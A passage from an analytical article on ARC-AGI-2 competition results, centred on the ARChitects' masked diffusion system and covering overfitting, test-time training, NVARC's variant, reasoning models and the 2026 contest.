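On ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation set, which the team kept out of training for this test, the main model solved about 30.5% of the puzzles when it was given the correct size. The second model predicted the size correctly about 85% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, the combined system should score

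$$0.305 \times 0.85 \approx 0.26$$

The ARChitects' best submission scored 21.67% on the public leaderboard. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the entry scored 16.53% on the private set. The entry won second place and $10,000, behind NVARC, which scored 24.03%.

The team suspects that it had overfitted to the evaluation set. The final model was trained on those puzzles, but the model that scored 30.5% was not, so any overfitting in that score would have come from choosing methods and settings partly by how well they did on the set. Chance could also explain much of the gap. For a system that solves about 20% of puzzles, the score on a random set of 120 has a standard deviation of nearly 4 points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of about 5. The drops from 26% to 21.67% and from 21.67% to 16.53% are both about 5 points or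 less.

However, the other teams' scores fell too. MindsAI went from 15.42% on the public leaderboard to 12.64% on the private set, and Barbadillo from 11.94% to 6.53%. This is probably partly because the leaderboard shows each team's best result. The ARChitects made 17 submissions with the diffusion model, and the best of 17 noisy scores is usually too high. It is less clear that the private set was harder. The organisers had matched the sets so that human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point, but puzzles that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for programs.

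The known scores of the old and new systems are as follows:

| System | Semi-private set | Private set |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 entry, unchanged | 2.5% | not reported |
| Barbadillo's version, four GPUs | 7% | not reported |
| Barbadillo's version, trained per puzzle | 11.94% | 6.53% |
| ARChitects' improved autoregressive system | 16.94% | not reported |
| ARChitects' masked diffusion system | 21.67% | 16.53% |

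The system in that row almost certainly produced Barbadillo's 6.53%. In *Exploring the combination of search and learn for the ARC25 challenge* (2025), he says his best leaderboard result came from small changes to the 2024 approach, and that his newer method solved none of the private puzzles.

The organisers say that the diffusion system improved substantially over the team's 2024 system. This is true compared with 2.5%, but most of the gain came before the team changed models. On the public leaderboard, the switch to diffusion added 4.7 points, or fewer than six puzzles. Its effect on the private set is unknown because neither the team nor the organisers give a private score for the improved autoregressive system. That score would have been about 13% if it had fallen by the same proportion as the diffusion system's, or about 9% if it had fallen as Barbadillo's did. The new model was probably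 better, but it is uncertain by how much.

### Failed experiments and the team's own criticisms

The team estimates that it had about a hundred ideas, tried a couple of dozen and found only a handful that improved accuracy. Much smaller language models, several changes to the network's architecture, and extra tokens for intermediate reasoning didn't help enough to keep.

The team's most ambitious failure was an attempt to generate new puzzles. It trained a 32-billion-parameter coding model to write programs that draw screens in the style of old Atari games, on grids of up to 30x30 cells. A prompt might describe the dashboard of a flight simulator or a close-up from a fighting game, and a second model that could process images judged whether the result looked like a game. The screens soon became convincing, but turning them into puzzles with a meaningful rule was hard. The team tried rewarding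 puzzles that were neither too easy nor too hard for its best solver. It also tried measuring how far each puzzle could be compressed, on the theory that a puzzle full of random detail has no rule to find.

Only about one in 50 to 100 of the generated puzzles seemed new and interesting enough to use. The team selected 150, partly by hand, and saw too little improvement to continue. The result is weak evidence against synthetic puzzles in general, since 150 is far fewer than the 200,000 ARC-Heavy examples in the late 2024 run, and NVARC's winning entry used synthetic data heavily.

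The team names three things it would do differently, including using one model to predict both the size and the contents of the grid. Any error in the size makes the whole answer wrong. The team used two models because of Kaggle's memory and time limits. But by its own figures, perfect size predictions would have raised the expected score only from 26% to 30.5%.

The team would also have started large training runs earlier. Lambda provided one to three GH200 machines throughout the contest, but 16 H100s only for the last two weeks, when the team made its biggest gains. Better models also made it quicker to test new ways of using them, and the team thinks it found the mask trick so late because it didn't have those models sooner.

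Finally, the team would train the model for the refinement loop. During training, the program could feed the model's prediction back in one or more times before measuring the error, so that the model learned to correct its own guesses. The team thinks this might remove the need for the delicate rescaling, but had no time to try it before the deadline.

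## What the results showed about test-time adaptation and progress

ARC Prize's organisers took the 2024 result as evidence that a program has to adapt to each new puzzle at test time. They reported that year that no system predicting answers directly, without such adaptation, had scored above 11%. The ARChitects concluded instead that the language model already had the ability to solve the puzzles and only needed the right conditions. A more sceptical reading is that much of the score came from symmetries particular to ARC and from a weak benchmark, since the 2020 teams had together solved 49% of the private puzzles by brute force.

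### Whether a model has to adapt

The ARChitects' figures seem to support the organisers, because test-time training added 26 points to their model's score on the public evaluation set. But the team added its components in one fixed order, starting with test-time training. The sequence doesn't include a run of the complete system without test-time training, so it can't show how much of the final 71.6% depends on it. Without that training, the 16 views might have made up for some of the lost points.

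Cole and Osman added augmented views and voting before test-time training, which still raised their score from 13 to 39. The ARChitects gained the same 26 points from test-time training without the augmented views. The exact match is a coincidence, since the models and puzzles were different, but the order in which the techniques were added probably doesn't explain much of the gain.

The evidence on ARC-AGI-2 is weaker. In *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, Nguyen and Trinh (2026) worked with the model behind NVARC, the 2025 winner, which uses the ARChitects' method. With test-time training, the model averaged 28.96% on the semi-private set over four runs. With its weights fixed, it scored 10.42% in a single run. However, that run also left out the depth-first search and used a different model to choose between the answers, so test-time training may account for only part of the difference.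 In a cleaner comparison on 30 synthetic puzzles, test-time training raised the number solved from 2 to 6. On 18 real test grids, the number rose from 2 to 3, which could easily be chance.

The 11% limit no longer holds. Cole and Osman's 13% on the private set was slightly above it, although they voted over several views, which is arguably more than direct prediction. A clearer exception is *BDH-CQ* (2026), a 150-million-parameter model that learns in context (from the examples in its input). It scored 29.5% on the public evaluation set, and auditors without access to its weights reproduced the score. Public scores tend to be higher than private ones, but if this one fell by a quarter, as the ARChitects' did from 71.6% public to 53.5% private, it would still be about 22%.

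The organisers' claim is better supported if adaptation includes any substantial computation about the new puzzle, such as reasoning in words. Qwen3.8-27B is an open reasoning model with 27 billion parameters. According to the ARC Prize measurements that Nguyen and Trinh cite, it scored 1.5% on ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set with reasoning turned off, 22.8% at low effort and 42.4% at the highest setting they list. The weights were the same at every setting. When Nguyen and Trinh trained the model on 37,201 examples to answer without reasoning, it scored only 2.08%.

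So a model that answers immediately does badly on the harder puzzles, but it doesn't need to change its weights to do well.

### What the model already knew

The ARChitects' test-time training took less than a minute per puzzle, which supports their interpretation. That seems too little time to teach a model what an object is or how to count, but it could be enough to get the model to apply what it already knows to the puzzle's rule.

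This interpretation is hard to test because test-time training can itself count as one of the right conditions. If a model fails without it, the ability may be missing or just inaccessible. The model may also have learned the relevant skills from RE-ARC in the first stage of training rather than from ordinary text.

Several small models have scored respectably without pretraining on language. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that Vakde trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one gaming GPU. It learned from the public training puzzles and the worked examples of the evaluation puzzles, with the test answers hidden. It solved 44% of the public evaluation set and also scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

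The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) does about as well as the ARChitects' model with roughly a thousandth as many parameters (7 million). It runs a small network repeatedly to improve its current answer, an approach broadly similar to the ARChitects' 2025 refinement loop. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's paper on TRM won the first-place paper prize in 2025. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports that a modified version scored 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2, which is 5.4 and 0.5 percentage points above the original.

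CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, is a more extreme case. It has only 76,000 parameters and trains on nothing but the puzzle it is trying to solve. It looks for the shortest description of the puzzle, because a grid with regularities takes less information to describe once a program has found the rule. It solved 20% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles, so test-time training can find some rules without any earlier training.

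These results count against the strongest version of the team's view, that test-time training only brings out existing knowledge. But the ARChitects' 71.6% is far above 44% or 50% on the same kind of test, and their larger model and longer preparation probably explain much of the difference. Most likely, a model does learn something new during test-time training, and it learns more from the same few examples if it already has relevant knowledge.

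The team also tested the system on ConceptARC, where it scored 73.3%, about the same as on the public evaluation set, although the version in the ICML paper had trained only on RE-ARC. It therefore wasn't tuned to one collection of puzzles. ConceptARC has the same grid format, colours and symmetries, though, so the score is only weak evidence of how the system would do on other kinds of problem.

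### Symmetries and weak puzzles

The sceptics are right that symmetries mattered a great deal. Using several views to generate and score answers added 23 points to the ARChitects' score, and Akyürek and colleagues found in experiments that test-time training depends on the transformations too. The ARChitects built in the rule that a rotated puzzle has a rotated answer, so the program didn't have to discover it.

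Under Chollet's definition of intelligence, a high score is less impressive when it relies on built-in knowledge. But he designed ARC to draw on basic notions such as symmetry, which people also bring to the puzzles, so using such knowledge isn't necessarily cheating. The more practical concern is that the method may not work where nobody knows the symmetries in advance.

The team also fine-tuned the system on 128,000 Sudoku puzzles, after which it solved 53% of the test puzzles without test-time training, which would have added little because every Sudoku has the same rules. The result shows that the rest of the method can work outside ARC. However, Sudoku also has useful symmetries, since a correct solution stays correct if we rotate the grid or swap two digits throughout. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the method would work on a harder test, such as interpreting a contract,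 where it is much less obvious which changes leave the answer intact.

The 49% figure counts a puzzle as solved if any team's program solved it, but nobody could have known in advance which program to trust on which puzzle. The best single entry in 2020 scored 20%, so the ARChitects' 53.5% was a much larger advance than a comparison with 49% implies. The 49% figure does show that short programs could express the rules of about half the private puzzles, and a benchmark like that can reward fast search more than an ability to learn.

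The unchanged 2024 system's 2.5% on ARC-AGI-2 also fits the sceptical reading, although symbolic search can still solve some of the harder set's puzzles. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents AlexNot, a solver with no neural network that uses evolutionary search to find programs that compress the examples well. It solved 13.33% of the public evaluation set in about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per puzzle. Combined with NVARC, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. That is 2.6 points, or about three puzzles, above NVARC's average in Nguyen and Trinh's runs. Their repeated runs of identical systems had a standard deviation of nearly 2 points, so one score isn't enough to show whether the combination helps.

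A solver uses induction if it writes a program for the rule, and transduction if it predicts the grid directly. The organisers say in their 2024 report that all the top entries combined the two, but the ARChitects describe only transduction in their paper. The winning entry therefore appears to be an exception, so combining the two can't have been necessary to win.

Induction alone did poorly on ARC-AGI-2 at first. Trelis, in *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, reports a semi-private score of 1.67% after three months of work. But programs can help check a direct answer. Nguyen and Trinh had Qwen3.8-27B write a Python function after each answer and ran it on the worked examples. If the function reproduced all the examples, they ranked its output first. This raised the number of correct public test grids from 41 to 50 out of 172 without losing any that were already correct. Of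 the 37 programs that passed the check, 27 were right on the test grid, so even a program that fits every example can have the wrong rule.

### NVARC's version of the method

The NVARC team was Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget of Nvidia. Chollet and colleagues describe its winning entry as an ensemble of an improved ARChitects-style model and parts of TRM. The language model that NVARC later released follows the ARChitects' plan closely, with different settings:

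| | ARChitects, ICML version | NVARC, released version |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 8 billion | 4 billion |
| Vocabulary | 64 tokens | 16 tokens |
| Test-time training | 64 augmented versions, rank 32 | 128 augmented versions, rank 256 |
| Search | 16 views, T = 9% | 16 views, T = 20% |
| Views for scoring | 16 | 8 |

NVARC also changed the final choice. Its program counts how often the search found an answer, and adds the average logarithm of the answer's probability over eight new views:

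$$\text{score}(s) = h(s) + \frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} \log \hat P(\phi_j(s) \mid \phi_j(p))$$

Here $h(s)$ is the number of times the search found answer $s$. The other term is the logarithm of the geometric mean, which ranks answers in the same order as the ARChitects' product. The formula therefore combines voting with the product of experts, and one more vote is worth as much as multiplying the geometric mean by $e$, or about 2.7. For example, an answer with 10 votes and a geometric mean of 0.2 scores 8.4, while one with 8 votes and a mean of 0.9 scores 7.9. The product alone would have ranked the second answer higher.

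The bigger difference was the preparation. NVARC trained its model on 3.26 million augmented samples from 104,539 puzzles, about 90% of them synthetic. Barbadillo's adaptation of the ARChitects' older system, which didn't have this preparation, scored 6.53% on the same private set. NVARC also used a different model and settings, so the 17-point gap doesn't measure the effect of the synthetic puzzles alone, but they are the most plausible main cause.

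More synthetic puzzles don't always help, however. Nguyen and Trinh generated 95,993 puzzles from 12,000 rules, and checked that each rule behaved differently from the others and that 12 simple shortcuts couldn't solve the puzzles. None of the NVARC models they trained on synthetic puzzles beat the 31.72% average of one they trained on 1,920 records of real ARC puzzles. They raised that average to 33.06% by changing how the program used its time and processors.

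One possible reason is that their synthetic puzzles didn't look enough like ARC. Only 10.2% of the output grids had the same shape as the input, compared with 69.8% in ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation set. In one experiment, training on another synthetic collection raised a model's accuracy on new puzzles from the same generator from 5.8% to 61.7%, but did not improve its accuracy on real ARC puzzles.

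### Reasoning models with fixed weights

Language models that reason at length before answering have since overtaken this approach. They read the worked examples, try out rules in words and check them, without changing their weights. The ARC-AGI-2 scores in the table are from the semi-private set, except NVARC's contest score, which is from the private set.

| System | Trains on the test puzzles | Score | Cost per puzzle |
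|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC, 2025 contest | yes | 24.03% | $0.20 |
| NVARC, tuned by Nguyen and Trinh | yes | 33.06% | contest hardware |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | no | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | no | 42.4% | $0.45 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | no | 56.67% | contest hardware |
| Land's search | no | 72.9% | $38.99 |

ARC Prize (2025) published the figures for Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, after the contest. At that time, test-time training was still the much cheaper way to get a moderate score. In February 2026, the method in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reached 72.9% by having commercial models produce many candidate answers and judge the reasoning behind them, at nearly 200 times NVARC's cost per puzzle. IntuitionLabs lists 84.6% for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in the same month.

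The cost advantage of test-time training has since shrunk. Qwen3.8-27B scored well above NVARC for about twice the price. It also fits on the contest's hardware, where Nguyen and Trinh estimate it can generate about 62,000 tokens per test grid in 12 hours. In 2025, Nvidia found long reasoning impractical under the contest's limits.

Nguyen and Trinh got their best score, 56.67%, from Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 125 billion parameters but uses only 6 billion for each token because it sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks. They removed some subnetworks to leave enough memory for several long attempts at once. They never trained this model on the hidden puzzles, and it scored more than 20 points above the best run of their tuned NVARC model.

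It is less certain how much of the rise reflects better reasoning. Chollet and colleagues suspect that developers' training data includes a lot of ARC material. When they tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, its reasoning used the correct ARC colours for the digits in the grids, though their prompt mentioned neither ARC nor its colours. The model probably knew the format, but that doesn't mean it had seen the semi-private puzzles or their answers.

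*PotARCin* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, at a low reasoning setting, produced the right grid for 89.1% of ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles but only 45.0% of a separate set called P-ARC. Familiarity with the public puzzles would explain the gap, though P-ARC may also be harder. Training on public puzzles seems unlikely to explain most of the rise in scores on hidden ones. Nguyen and Trinh's extra training on real puzzles added less than 3 points to NVARC's score. They also fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on 1,036 of its own successful solutions, which produced no measurable gain in accuracy per attempt. This result is ambiguous, because a model already trained heavily on ARC might not benefit from more ARC training.

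In 2024, the organisers forecast that test-time training would spread from 2026. The technique has become common in small systems built for ARC, but the leading general models improved on the benchmark in other ways. The Decoder reported in spring 2026 that ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 were effectively saturated, largely because of scaffolding, the software that organises a model's attempts and checks. Developers may be using test-time training without saying so, but on ARC the forecast looks mostly wrong so far.

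### The 2026 contest

The 2026 contest was the last to use ARC-AGI-2, and the rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* guaranteed the Grand Prize to the top score even if it was below 85%. The guarantee wasn't needed. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% on the private set in the results of 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%. Members of the public had solved 66% of test grids, a much lower score, when the organisers tried out the puzzles, although the two groups of puzzles weren't identical.

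Faisal doesn't explain how the winning systems worked, so it is unclear whether they used test-time training or any of the ARChitects' code. The 2024 method probably wasn't enough by itself, since Nguyen and Trinh's best run with it reached only 34.86% under the contest's limits. It is more plausible that the winners started from a strong open reasoning model. But they could have combined one with test-time training, and second place went to Tufa Labs, where the MindsAI team now works. Faisal names only the top two teams, so it is also unclear whether the ARChitects entered.

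A 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, according to Faisal. That is higher than any 2025 entry, with about a hundredth as many parameters as the ARChitects' models. Progress was therefore not limited to large pretrained models.

The winning scores are stronger evidence of progress than commercial models' scores, because the programs ran offline, on limited hardware, and on puzzles that had stayed secret. But developers had years to study the format and could prepare with large collections of similar puzzles, so the scores are weaker evidence of intelligence in Chollet's sense.

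ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, was meant to be less predictable. It puts a program in an interactive environment without giving it the rules or the goal. The Decoder reported that every leading model initially scored below 1%. Faisal reports that by December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 81.2% on the organisers' standard setup. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on that setup and 100% with software that let it keep its reasoning between moves.
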